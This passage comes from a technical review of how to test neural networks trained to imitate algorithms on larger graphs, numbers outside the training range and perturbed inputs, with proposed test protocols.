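| Strongly connected components | 94.2 / 64.4 | 96.2 / 75.6 | 94.5 / 65.6 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 64.5 / 0 | 52.0 / 0 | 63.8 / 0 |
| Average of nine tasks | 87.9 / 50.8 | 86.9 / 57.8 | 84.8 / 45.2 |

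Performance on depth-first search falls mainly because the graphs are larger, while performance on Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all nodes, falls mainly because nodes have more neighbours. In an ordinary length test, both drops would have looked like effects of size. The comparison does not fully separate the two effects, because the networks in the middle column trained on 32-node graphs and the others on 16-node graphs. That may be why the networks did better on Floyd–Warshall with both changes than with more neighbours alone.

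Mahdavi and colleagues merged the CLRS-30 tasks that had the same inputs and outputs, which left 24 tasks. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raised the average test score from 60.93% to 69.23%, more than half of the total gain. Random position codes then raised it to 71.11%, and a combination of two network types raised it to 74.33%. All of these networks ran for 32 steps at every input size.

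Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, changed training inputs in ways that leave the algorithm's next step the same, and trained the network to predict the same step for each version. They reported up to threefold improvements on larger CLRS inputs. He and Vitercik (2025), in *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained networks to imitate approximation algorithms for harder problems, added optimal solutions for small instances to the training data, and tested on larger graphs. The best networks now average above 97% on CLRS-30, so the 74.33% score is out of date, but the objection to uniform test graphs applies to the newer scores too.

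### SALSA-CLRS

CLRS-30 is also hard to extend to much larger graphs. It represents every problem as a complete graph and marks which edges are real, so memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark whose networks send messages only along real edges. It has six tasks: breadth-first search, depth-first search, shortest paths, maximum spanning trees, maximal independent sets (sets of unconnected nodes to which no other node can be added) and eccentricity (the greatest distance from a given node to any other).

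The training graphs have at most 16 nodes, while the test graphs have 16, 80, 160, 800 or 1,600. They come in three types, which makes 15 test sets. For the Erdős–Rényi graphs, Minder and colleagues set

$$p = c\,\frac{\ln n}{n}$$

with $c$ drawn between 1 and 2. This keeps most graphs connected while the average degree grows slowly, from about $2.8c$ at 16 nodes to $7.4c$ at 1,600. Watts–Strogatz graphs are rings of nodes with a few random shortcuts. Delaunay graphs join random points in the plane into triangles and have fewer than six neighbours per node on average.

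Accuracy depended on the type of graph as much as on its size. On breadth-first search at 1,600 nodes, the network RecGNN got 99.2% of nodes right on Erdős–Rényi graphs and 55.6% on Delaunay graphs. On eccentricity at 800 nodes, the network PGN was right on every Erdős–Rényi graph and on no Delaunay graph. Delaunay graphs are deeper, so their eccentricities are larger, which Minder and colleagues suggest may be one reason for the poor results. Even networks that got 98% to 99% of nodes right on 800-node Erdős–Rényi graphs solved fewer than 5% of those graphs completely.

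### Correct hints and premature floods

A SALSA-CLRS graph can have 100 times as many nodes as the training graphs and still be shallow. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) point out in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* that breadth-first search takes about five steps on the benchmark's 1,600-node Erdős–Rényi graphs and about 23 on its Delaunay graphs, which are sparse. No existing test set was both deep and dense, so they built new ones that are.

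Their network runs breadth-first search one round at a time. At each step it receives the set of nodes reached so far, which is also the hint, and outputs an updated set. It carries a hidden state of 128 numbers per node from one step to the next. It also receives each node's degree divided by eight, which breadth-first search does not need. They trained it on 6,000 SALSA-CLRS graphs of at most 16 nodes and repeated the training with 23 seeds, which set the initial weights and data order.

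All 23 networks were perfect on mazes with 1,024 nodes, an average of two neighbours per node and an average depth of 403. The deep and dense test graphs were chains of up to 64 groups. Each group had 16 nodes, all connected to each other, and two edges joined it to the next group. The longest chains also had 1,024 nodes, but they averaged 15 neighbours per node and a depth of 77. On these chains, 17 networks were perfect and six failed.

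The six models that failed had reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. On the long chains, they were correct at first but then marked nodes as reached before the search had got to them, which Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call a premature flood. Training did little to prevent this because 99% of the training graphs were at most five steps deep. After step five, only 156 of the 61,200 nodes in the training set remained to be reached.

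They measure how far a search stays correct by its exact-timing radius, the largest distance $r$ such that, at every distance up to $r$, the network marks at least 95% of nodes as reached at exactly the right step. A perfect network has a radius of 108 on the longest chains, while the six failures had radii of 5, 11, 16, 19, 24 and 25. Per-node accuracy is less informative, since always pointing to the lowest-numbered neighbour gets about 54% of the pointers right on the mazes.

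They then looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time in the trained networks:

- Resetting the hidden state to zero every four steps, while keeping the set of reached nodes, repaired five of the six networks. The sixth flooded too early for the reset to help. The fault was therefore in the hidden state.
- Replacing the degree input with a typical value, 1.0, repaired all six.
- Raising the degree input brought the flood forward. In one network it began after 48 steps at an input of 1.6, after 16 at 1.9 and after 2 at 3.0. At 1.9, all six networks flooded even on a maze.
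- Giving the network a typical degree input for the first steps and then the true one tested whether it was counting steps. A counter would flood at its usual step, and a state that only the high input disturbs would flood later by the length of the delay. No network met the criterion for counting. Three behaved as the second explanation predicts, and three fell in between.

In the training graphs, 99% of degree inputs were at most 1.38, and only one node had the highest value, 1.88. Every node in the chains had a value of at least 1.88. During training, the networks had received such inputs so rarely, and for so few steps, that a wrong response did not raise the loss.

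The same study shows why density needs its own test. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi kept random graphs at 800 nodes and set $p = d/(n-1)$ for several degrees $d$. Average accuracy per node was 99.9% at degree 9, 88% at degree 13, 53% at degree 17 and 26% at degree 25. Always choosing the lowest-numbered neighbour gets 25% at degree 25. The graphs became shallower as degree rose, so neither size nor depth explains the decline. Networks without the degree input had perfect accuracy at every density. If degree had risen with size in the test, this failure would have looked like a failure on longer inputs.

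Removing the degree input is not always enough. When averages over neighbours were also replaced with sums, 15 of 23 networks failed on the long chains, because a sum over 15 neighbours is larger than a typical sum in training. Some of SALSA-CLRS's own networks also flooded, although they receive no degree input and take maximums instead of sums. Among runs that fit the training-size graphs, floods occurred in three of seven for GIN, one of ten for PGN and none of eight for RecGNN. The floods began at nearly the same step on mazes and on dense chains, so density did not trigger them. Only one of these failures was visible on the benchmark's own test graphs, where a GIN network flooded from about step 18 on 199 of 200 large Delaunay graphs.

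Adding 200 dense chains to the 6,000 training graphs removed every failure of the main network. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend checking the range of every input and every sum or average inside the network, and testing on deep graphs, including dense ones. The range check would have caught the degree problem but not the floods that start at a fixed step, which only testing on deep graphs exposes. They studied one algorithm, so the rate of six in 23 may not hold for other algorithms.

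### Impossible instances and answers that do not fit

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, gave language models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain point. In one puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left together. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so the test had marked models wrong on puzzles with no solution. Running a correct algorithm on the test first, known as an exact-solver check, would have revealed this.

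Lawsen's other objection concerned the Tower of Hanoi, where moving $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. At about ten tokens per move, a full answer takes 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. Shojaee and colleagues allowed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models at most 64,000 tokens, so those models could not write out the full answer for 13 disks, regardless of their reasoning ability. But most models were failing before nine disks, and eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early.

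The impossibility objection has held up better than the one about output limits. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably moved 100 pairs with a four-person boat but struggled with five pairs and a three-person boat, so more pairs did not mean a harder puzzle. In a later revision, Shojaee and colleagues limited their River Crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs and kept their conclusion that accuracy collapses. These experiments used models from 2025 and are weak evidence about current ones.

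### A protocol for length tests

1. Check the instances. Run an exact solver on every test set, confirm that each instance has an answer, and confirm that the longest answer fits within the network's output limit.
2. Build a ladder of sizes. If training stops at 16 items, test at 16, 32, 64 and so on up to at least 1,024, with numbers from the training range. Include new instances of the training size from the test generator, because a low score there cannot be due to length. Use about 1,000 instances per size. With 32, as in CLRS-30, the standard error of whole-instance accuracy can be 9 percentage points.
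3. Control density. On the main ladder, keep the average degree at its training value by setting $p = d/(n-1)$, and treat disconnected graphs the same way at every size. Then fix one size and vary the degree.
4. Control depth. At a fixed size, compare shallow random graphs with mazes and with chains of dense groups, so that the tests include graphs that are both deep and dense. Longer chains give a separate ladder of depths.
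5. Compare ranges. Record the position codes, the other inputs, the sums and averages inside the network, the correct answers and the label share for the training set and each test set. Where a value is rare or absent in training, replace it with a typical one and run the test again. If the score recovers, length was not the cause.
6. State the rule for running steps before testing. It should depend only on the input. For breadth-first search, $n-1$ steps are always enough. Many benchmarks use the textbook algorithm's own number of steps, but this tells the network when to stop and, on a task like eccentricity, nearly gives away the answer. Also run the network for twice as long, since a correct search does not change its answer after it has finished.
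7. Choose the final network without using the test sets. Training-size accuracy cannot rank networks that are all nearly perfect, so either fix the length of training in advance or use a separate validation set of intermediate size, and report that the choice relied on larger inputs.
8. For each size, report the accuracy per item, the share of instances with no errors and, for step-by-step tasks, the exact-timing radius. If the radius stops growing while the graphs get deeper, the network is failing after a certain number of steps.

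## Experiments with numbers outside the training range

New numbers can change a problem, just as extra nodes can. To interpret a low score on a magnitude test, the tester has to know which changes to the numbers don't affect the correct answer.

### Changes with a known effect on the answer

Suppose a graph has edges of length 1 from S to M and from M to T, and a direct edge of length 3 from S to T. The shortest route from S to T goes through M and has length 2. Multiplying every edge length by 10 makes the route through M 20 long and the direct edge 30, so the route through M is still shorter. Adding 10 to every edge length makes the route through M 22 long and the direct edge 13, so the direct edge is now shorter. Adding a constant $a$ to every edge lengthens a route of $k$ edges by $ka$, so routes with more edges lengthen more. In this graph, the direct edge becomes the shortest route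 when $a$ exceeds 1.

The table lists the main problem symmetries of the tasks whose inputs contain numbers. The factor $c$ is always positive.

| Task | Change with a known effect | Change that can alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| All-pairs shortest paths | Multiply all edges by $c$: same routes, distances times $c$ | Add a constant to every edge |
| 0/1 knapsack | Multiply all weights and the capacity by $c$: same selection. Multiply all values by $c$: same selection, total times $c$ | Add a constant to every weight or every value |
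| Convex hull | Move, rotate or scale all points together: same hull points | Square every coordinate |
| Quickselect | Apply any increasing function to the numbers: same position | Anything that reorders the numbers |
| Subset sum | Multiply the numbers and the target by $c$: same answer | Add a constant to every number |
| 3SUM | Multiply the numbers and the target by $c$, or add $a$ to every number and $3a$ to the target: same answer | Add $a$ to every number and leave the target alone |
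| Balanced partition | Multiply all numbers by $c$: same split, difference times $c$ | Add a constant to every number |
| Coin change | Multiply the coins and the amount by $c$: same number of coins | Add a constant to every coin |

Adding a constant to every input value is harmless when all candidate answers contain the same number of items, because their totals then change by the same amount. This is true of 3SUM, where every candidate has three numbers, and of minimum spanning trees, where every spanning tree of $n$ nodes has $n-1$ edges. It is not true of subset sum, where candidate answers can differ in size.

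Shortest paths have a less obvious symmetry, which Mohsenvand uses. Give each node $u$ a number $\varphi(u)$ and change the length of each directed edge to

$$W'(u,v) = W(u,v) + \varphi(u) - \varphi(v)$$

Along any route the intermediate terms cancel, so all routes between the same two nodes change in length by the same amount. If $\varphi$ is 20 at S, 10 at M and 0 at T, the three edge lengths become 11, 11 and 23, and the route through M is still shorter by 1, at 22 against 23. A tester can therefore change the ratios between edge lengths without changing which route is shortest. Some choices of $\varphi$ produce negative lengths, which a tester may want to exclude.

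### When a new range makes a new problem

Shifting the range of input values can make a problem trivial. Suppose a network is trained to find shortest-path distances on complete graphs with edge lengths from 1 to 10, then tested on lengths from 101 to 110. Any route with two or more edges is at least 202 long, while a direct edge is at most 110. The direct edge is therefore always the shortest path, and a program that copies its input to its output gets every distance right. The same happens on complete graphs whenever the upper end of the range is less than twice the lower end.

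Widening the range of numbers can also change how many subset-sum instances have a solution. Eight whole numbers from 1 to 10 have 255 non-empty subsets, whose sums are at most 80, so many targets up to 80 have a solution. If the numbers run from 1 to 1,000, the sums can reach 8,000, and the 255 subsets can match at most 3.2% of the possible targets. Most answers then change from yes to no, unless the generator deliberately includes solvable instances. Multiplying the original numbers and targets by 100 would also extend the range of numbers to 1,000, but without changing any answers.

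Testers should report results for rescalings that preserve the problem's structure separately from results for shifts that change ratios, signs or the number of items in a typical answer. A solver that fails after such a rescaling has failed to handle scale. Failure after the other shifts may have other causes, and success may only mean that the problem became easier.

### Normalized and rank baselines

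Ordinary preprocessing can handle a pure rescaling. Let $s(x)$ be the average edge length in an instance $x$. The tester trains a network $h$ on inputs divided by their own average, and multiplies its answer back:

$$h_{\mathrm{norm}}(x) = s(x)\,h\!\left(\frac{x}{s(x)}\right)$$

Since $s(cx) = c\,s(x)$, the output satisfies $h_{\mathrm{norm}}(cx) = c\,h_{\mathrm{norm}}(x)$ for any network $h$. Knapsack needs one scale factor for the weights and capacity and another for the values. When the answers are labels, the output doesn't need to be multiplied by $s(x)$. If a new architecture does no better than this baseline on rescaled inputs, dividing the inputs by $s(x)$ is enough to match its advantage on that test.

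A second baseline replaces each number with its rank, so that 3, 9, 4 becomes 1, 3, 2. This loses nothing for Quickselect, and a network that receives ranks gives the same answer after any change to the numbers that preserves their order. For shortest paths, ranking discards necessary information. The edges 1, 1 and 3 in the small graph become 1, 1 and 2, so both routes from S to T have length 2. If a network does well on shortest paths from ranks alone, the test instances probably require little arithmetic.

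Mohsenvand checked a similar invariance on 41 trained networks that receive numbers only through comparisons. None of their 5,303,808 answers changed when he recoded the inputs in a way that kept these comparisons the same. The theorem behind the design guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software is correct. In the same test, another of his networks, which receives the numbers themselves, changed up to 636 of 2,048 answers (31%) on Bellman–Ford.

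### What counts as an unseen number

How a network encodes numbers determines what a magnitude test can measure. Some networks store a separate learned vector for each whole number. If 300 never occurs in training, its vector keeps its random starting value, and the network has no information that 300 lies between 299 and 301. A failure on 300 is then weak evidence about the rest of the network.

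In *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) used eight-bit binary inputs, gave each bit its own learned vector, and represented a number by the sum of the vectors for its "on" bits. They trained the network to add using only some of the numbers from 0 to 255, then tested it on the rest. It scored 100% after training on 89 of the 256 numbers, 99.00% with 76 and 96.53% with 64.

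These numbers were new to the network but within the training range. In a random selection of 64 numbers, each bit is set in about 32, so every bit's vector receives training. The number 256 would need a ninth bit, for which the network has no vector. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network can recombine familiar bits, but it doesn't show whether the network can handle larger numbers.

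The encoding also affects ordinary accuracy. Yan and colleagues trained transformers to sort lists of up to eight numbers and made 40% of the test data harder by using numbers close in value. At length eight, their modified transformer scored 99.00% with binary inputs and 89.56% with a separate code for each number. When two architectures differ in both encoding and attention, the encoding alone could therefore produce a gap this large.

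When inputs are real numbers, almost every test number is new, even in-distribution. An unseen number such as 1.2837 isn't hard merely because it is new, so a magnitude test has to use numbers outside the training range. A single network can take both categorical and real-valued inputs. The knapsack solver in *KNARsack* (Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues, 2025) receives item weights as categories, from 1 to 8 in the experiments, and item values as real numbers from 0 to 1. It can therefore be tested on an item value of 9, but not on a weight above its largest category.

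### Why squared error has to be normalized

If a network makes the same percentage errors on answers that are $c$ times larger, its mean squared error rises by a factor of $c^2$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i (c\hat y_i - c y_i)^2 = c^2 \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2$$

Data from *Positional Attention* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues, 2024) show how misleading the raw figure can be. One of the paper's tasks is to compute the running sums of a list. For each training list, the generator draws two bounds between −2 and 2 and then draws the numbers uniformly between them. For test lists, it draws the bounds between $-2c$ and $2c$ and rejects any pair that falls entirely within the training range.

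One of the networks the study tested was a graph convolutional network, a simple message-passing network. The first two columns below show the study's results on a complete graph, and the last two show results with two kinds of normalization. On lists of eight numbers, the study's usual length, a program that always answers zero has an expected squared error of 18 in training and $18(c^2+1)$ in the tests.

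| Scale factor $c$ | Squared error | Divided by $c^2$ | Divided by the error of always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 21 | 5.3 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 43 | 4.8 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 74 | 4.6 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 120 | 4.8 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 480 | 4.8 | 0.26 |

The network is poor at every scale and only slightly worse on large numbers than on small ones, even though its raw error rises more than a hundredfold. Dividing the error by $c^2$ removes most of the growth but leaves a jump at $c = 2$, mainly because the rejection step removes a quarter of the lists there, and those lists contain only small numbers. Dividing by the error of a trivial baseline on the same test instances corrects for both the scale and the rejected lists.

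Accuracy with a fixed tolerance also depends on the size of the numbers. A network with a 3% error gives the correct whole number after rounding when the answer is 10, but not when it is 100. Back de Luca and colleagues scored some tests by rounding and counted a whole list as wrong if any entry was wrong. They point out that such scores should fall quickly as the numbers grow. Percentage error avoids this problem, and Nerem and colleagues proved a guarantee in this form for shortest paths. However, it is unusable when correct answers can be zero, as in balanced partition. In that case, the tester can divide the error by the sum of the input numbers.

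### Networks without bias terms

Some architectures handle scale without a separate normalization step. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, call a function homogeneous if

$$f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x) \quad \text{for all } \lambda > 0$$

Multiplying every edge length in a graph by a positive factor multiplies the shortest distances by the same factor. An ordinary network's outputs usually don't scale this way because each unit adds a constant, called a bias, to its weighted inputs. For example, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+1)$ outputs 3 for an input of 1 and 21 for an input of 10, when scaling would require 30. Without the bias, it outputs 2 and 20. Tang and colleagues removed every bias and allowed only homogeneous activation functions such as ReLU.

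They trained networks on 10,000 graphs of 4 to 33 nodes, with edge lengths from 0.5 to 1.5, to predict the shortest distance between two nodes. The tests kept the same distribution of graph sizes but scaled the range of edge lengths by 2, 4 and 16 (to 1–3, 2–6 and 8–24). The figures are average errors as a fraction of the correct distance.

| Network | 0.5–1.5 (training) | 1–3 | 2–6 | 8–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
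| Graph convolutional network | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Graph attention network | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Path network | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Path network without biases | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Same, with a learned stopping rule | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The path network imitates a step of Bellman–Ford, but it was still sensitive to changes of scale. On the largest range, its error was close to that of the two general-purpose networks. Removing the biases kept the error at 3% throughout. Tang and colleagues attribute the slow rise in the last row to the learned stopping rule, which uses a sigmoid function that is not homogeneous.

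The constant 3% error should not count as evidence that the network learned a shortest-path rule. A homogeneous network keeps the same percentage error under rescaling even if its weights are random. Training affects only the size of that error, which an in-distribution test could measure just as well. Learning more about such a network requires changing the ratios between edge lengths. The graphs also made the task easy. They were lobster graphs, which are trees, so there was only one simple route between any two nodes and the solver never had to choose between a route with many short edges and one with a few long edges.

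Homogeneity can also help when the input numbers stay within their training range. Požgaj and colleagues trained their knapsack solver to fill in the dynamic-programming table on problems with at most 16 items and a capacity of at most 16. In their length tests, item values still lie between 0 and 1, but the best total value grows with the number of items and the capacity, so table entries can exceed any seen in training. Making the table-building part homogeneous raised the share of exactly correct selections from 13.5% to 61.5% with 64 items and a capacity of 16, and from 17.7% to 51.0% with 32 items and a capacity of 32.

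The two versions were nearly equal in-distribution, at 90.6% and 90.1%. The large gains suggest that much of the apparent length failure was due to magnitudes inside the network. But scale was not the only obstacle, because neither version solved any instance with 64 items and a capacity of 64. These figures are imprecise because they are averages over three training runs with only 64 test instances per setting.

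The second part of the same solver, which reads the table and picks the items, needs the item weights but not their values. When Požgaj and colleagues supplied the values anyway, the network generalized worse to larger instances, apparently because it used them as a shortcut. Removing an input the algorithm does not need also removes one way for out-of-range numbers to cause errors.

### Attention weights that ignore the numbers

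In a standard attention layer, the input numbers affect both the items being combined and the weight each item gets. If the query and key vectors are proportional to the input, doubling the input multiplies every score by four. At temperature 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 8, 4 and 0, which raises the top weight from 0.67 to 0.98. This sharper weighting might help the layer find a maximum, but it distorts an average, and in both cases later layers receive a mixture unlike any in training.

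Back de Luca and colleagues removed this dependence by computing the attention weights from position codes $P$ alone:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big((PW_Q)(PW_K)^{\top}\big)$$

The numbers still pass through the layer as values, but they cannot affect the weights. This suits algorithms whose pattern of communication is fixed in advance. For example, one can find the minimum of eight numbers by comparing fixed pairs, then the four winners, then the last two. A small ReLU network can compute each comparison exactly without any bias:

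$$\min(a,b) = \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)\big]$$

For 3 and 9 this gives (12 − 0 − 0 − 6)/2 = 3. The formula is exact at every scale, but training may find other weights.

The experiments compared the positional transformer with a standard transformer of the same depth and width on running sums, running minimums, running medians, sorting and the largest sum of a consecutive stretch. Both were trained on numbers from −2 to 2. On numbers ten times larger, the standard transformer's median squared error was about 830 times that of the positional transformer on running sums, 350 times on running minimums and 700 times on sorting. Within the training range, the standard transformer was slightly better on sums and clearly better on minimums, so in-distribution scores on those two tasks did not show which network would do better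 on larger numbers.

The choice of normalization does not affect these ratios, since both networks were evaluated on the same test, but it does affect the comparison with each network's own training-range error. Back de Luca and colleagues write that they divided the squared error "by the scale factor". If this means $c^2$, the positional transformer's error on sorting rose about sixfold. If it means $c$, the properly normalized error fell by about 40%. The positional transformer is far more stable in either case, but a reader cannot tell whether it degraded at all on sorting.

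Back de Luca and colleagues also examined the attention weights of a standard transformer trained to sort. They multiplied one list by factors from 1 to 8, which leaves the order of its items unchanged. The weights changed greatly, and in the deeper layers they changed even between factors 1 and 2. This fits the idea that the attention had adapted to the training range, which the researchers offer only as a possible explanation.

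A further experiment separated the attention weights from the values by retraining only the matrices that produce the values, for 20 passes through data with numbers ten times larger than the original. The positional transformer's normalized error on sums fell from 0.0013 to 0.000013, close to its error within the training range, while the standard transformer's error was still 0.12. This is no longer an out-of-distribution test, since both models had now trained on large numbers, but it suggests that the positional transformer's fixed attention weights were already adequate for them.

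The positional transformer needed more layers than the standard one, and did poorly on new symbols, in a task where each step depends on finding a matching symbol elsewhere in the sequence. Many graph problems are similar, because the edges determine which nodes should communicate. The positional transformer's fixed position codes also restrict its use on longer inputs. Its results are therefore good evidence about value ranges on short lists, but weak evidence about shortest paths or knapsack.

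### Tests that change several things at once

Back de Luca and colleagues also trained networks to read a list of named categories with values and to report, for example, the smallest value among four of them. They trained the networks on categories 1 to 20 with values up to 5, then tested them on categories 21 to 40 with values up to 50 and a new kind of irrelevant entry. The positional transformer did better, but the tests changed all three things at once, so the results don't show how much of either network's error came from the larger values.

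*Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (2026) has a design that makes it possible to partly separate the effect of rescaling weights from the effect of introducing negative ones. In Max-Cut, the goal is to split a graph's nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest total weight. Multiplying all weights by a positive number leaves the best split unchanged, but introducing negative weights can change it because cutting an edge with negative weight lowers the total.

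The network trained on 100-node graphs with an edge probability of 0.5 and weights of 0 or 1, along with smaller graphs made by merging nodes. The test sets vary the number of nodes, the edge probability and the weights. Two of them differ from the 100-node training graphs only in their weights. One uses whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the other uses whole numbers from −10 to 10, so comparing them isolates the effect of negative weights fairly well. The sparse graphs with weights of −1, 0 and 1 change both sign and density.

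In the same study, a version of the network with LayerNorm, which rescales each node's features separately, generalized much worse to the new weights than one with GraphNorm, which normalizes each feature across the whole graph. One likely reason is that rescaling nodes separately discards the relative size of their numbers. The LayerNorm version did generalize well to larger graphs after training on sparse graphs with a broader range of weights, so the training distribution also contributed to the poor generalization. For a normalized baseline, this favors dividing a whole instance by one factor over rescaling each node.

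### A protocol for magnitude tests

1. List the problem's symmetries before choosing a range. For each planned change, write down whether the answer should stay the same, scale by a known factor or require a new label.
2. Fix the size. Keep the number of items, the density of graphs and the number of steps the network runs at their training values.
3. Check the encoding. Confirm that every network in the comparison can receive the test numbers, and run an exact solver on them in the numerical precision the network uses. Standard 32-bit numbers represent every whole number exactly only up to 16,777,216, so larger subset-sum instances may change when the computer rounds them.
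4. Test pure rescaling on the same instances. Multiply each one by factors such as 0.1, 2, 4, 10 and 100, and by 1 as a control. Since only the scale differs, any change in the normalized answer is the network's error and not a matter of which instances the generator drew.
5. Test changes of structure separately. Widen the ratio between the largest and smallest numbers, add a constant, or introduce negative numbers, one at a time. Compute new labels with an exact solver, and report how the label share and the typical number of items or edges in an answer changed.
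6. Report how many test instances really leave the training range. With lists of two numbers and a scale factor of 2, Back de Luca and colleagues calculate that up to 44% of their test lists could still lie entirely within it. With eight numbers and a factor of 10, the limit is 0.34%.
7. Train the baselines. Include a network with normalized inputs, a network with ranks, and a simple program suited to the task, such as one that returns the direct edge.
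8. Normalize the errors. Divide squared error by $c^2$ for pure rescalings, or by a trivial baseline's error on the same instances, and state the formula. Where the answer includes a choice, such as a route or a selection of items, also report how often that choice is correct. Count an output that is not a number as an error. Back de Luca and colleagues left such outputs out when they tested the language model GPT-2, which can only make the model look better.

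## Perturbed inputs: random noise and attacks with known answers

Published perturbation tests differ in how they alter an instance and in which answer they count as correct, so the same score can mean very different things.

### Three tests that share a name

Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number in the list 3, 7, 1, 9. The answer is 3. If a tester changes the 7 to a 2, the answer becomes 2.

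In the simplest test, the tester changes numbers in the list at random and recomputes the answer, so a correct solver scores 100%. This is an ordinary out-of-distribution test whose instances lie close to familiar ones. Random noise is also common in tests on delivery routes. *Learning Constraints-Based Adaptive Hypergraph Neural Networks for Solving Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) reports that noise in customers' demands lowered its network's performance by 3.42% to 6.38% and a rival network's by 2.27% to 8.24%.

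Another kind of test changes the numbers at random but keeps the old answer. Suppose the tester replaces one randomly chosen number in the list with a random whole number from 1 to 10 and still counts 3 as correct. The second smallest number is still 3 after only 20 of the 40 equally likely replacements, so a correct solver scores 50%. This is a denoising test, because a high score requires recovering the answer for the original numbers, which the network never received. Hashemi and colleagues' perturbation test is also of this kind, because they compute most of the labels before they alter the inputs.

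A denoising test makes sense if the noise represents measurement error. But its best possible score is usually below 100%, and the tester has to state it. For a classification task with answer $Y$ and altered input $\tilde x$, that score is

$$\text{best accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\Big[\max_{y} P(Y=y \mid \tilde x)\Big]$$

The best predictor gives whichever original answer is most probable given the altered input. For example, draw two different whole numbers from 1 to 10, then replace one of them, picked at random, with a number from 11 to 20. The task is to say which position originally held the smaller number. A correct solver picks the smaller number in the altered pair, which is always the one that was not replaced, and is right half the time. A better predictor ignores the number above 10 and guesses from the remaining original number. If that number is 7, the replaced number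 was probably smaller. This predictor is right 78% of the time, and no predictor can do better. A network that scores 70% therefore beats a correct solver by 20 points without being any better at comparing numbers.

The most demanding test searches for the allowed change that does the most damage. Geisler and colleagues write the resulting loss as

$$\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,Y)=\max_{\tilde x\in G(x,Y)}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),\tilde Y\big),\qquad \tilde Y=h(\tilde x,x,Y)$$

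Here $x$ is the original instance, $Y$ its answer and $f_\theta$ the network. $G$ is the set of allowed changes, and $h$ is the rule that gives the correct answer after a change. The budget is the size of the largest allowed change. Testing with random noise estimates the average loss over $G$, while searching for the change with the highest loss estimates the maximum.

### The exact-solver check

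Running an exact algorithm on a test shows whether the labels are correct for the altered inputs. The algorithm has to receive the same altered inputs as the network, after any rounding, clipping or sorting. If it scores below 100%, some labels are wrong for those inputs. On the list test above, it would score 50% because the labels belong to the original lists.

If two routes tie for the shortest, the algorithm may return one when the label is the other, so the tester should compare the routes' lengths or accept any optimal route.

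The check takes almost no time for eight small numbers, but an exact solver may take too long on large NP-hard instances. The tester can then run the check on small instances and use only changes with a proven effect on the answer.

### Why a small change is not a small matter

Attacking a network with tiny changes to its input is an idea from image recognition. If every pixel of a cat photograph changes imperceptibly, the photograph still shows a cat, so the old label remains correct. In *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024) explain that moving a single city slightly can change the whole optimal route, so keeping the changes small does not guarantee that the old answer is still correct. The changes also need not be small, because any set of cities is a valid routing problem.

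Varma and Yoshida (2019), in *Average Sensitivity of Graph Algorithms*, measured how much the output of an algorithm $A$ changes when a graph $G=(V,E)$ loses one random edge:

$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim E}\big[d_{\mathrm{Ham}}(A(G),\,A(G-e))\big]$$

The Hamming distance $d_{\mathrm{Ham}}$ counts the entries in which two outputs differ. On a ring of 100 nodes, there are two shortest paths between opposite nodes, each with 50 edges. Deleting a random edge breaks whichever path the algorithm returns half the time, and the algorithm then has to switch to the other path. Every correct algorithm is this unstable on the ring, and Varma and Yoshida show that choosing between the paths at random does not help.

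Two correct algorithms can also differ in stability. Kruskal's and Prim's algorithms both find minimum spanning trees, but on a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, Kruskal's has an average sensitivity of at most about $n/m$, while Prim's can reach a value proportional to $m$ under a natural tie-breaking rule. An algorithm that always returns the same output has zero sensitivity but is useless, so a tester should compare the change in a network's output with the change in the correct answer rather than with zero.

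### Geisler and colleagues' sound perturbations

A search may try hundreds of changes per instance, which can make it impractical to rerun an exact solver after each one. Geisler and colleagues avoided these reruns by using sound perturbations, which are changes after which the instance's new answer is known from a proof. They worked out rules for such changes in two hard problems.

The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A formula is a list of clauses, such as ($v_1$ or $v_2$ or not $v_3$) and ($v_1$ or $v_3$). Each entry in a clause is called a literal. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true, and the formula is true if all its clauses are. Three kinds of change keep the answer the same:

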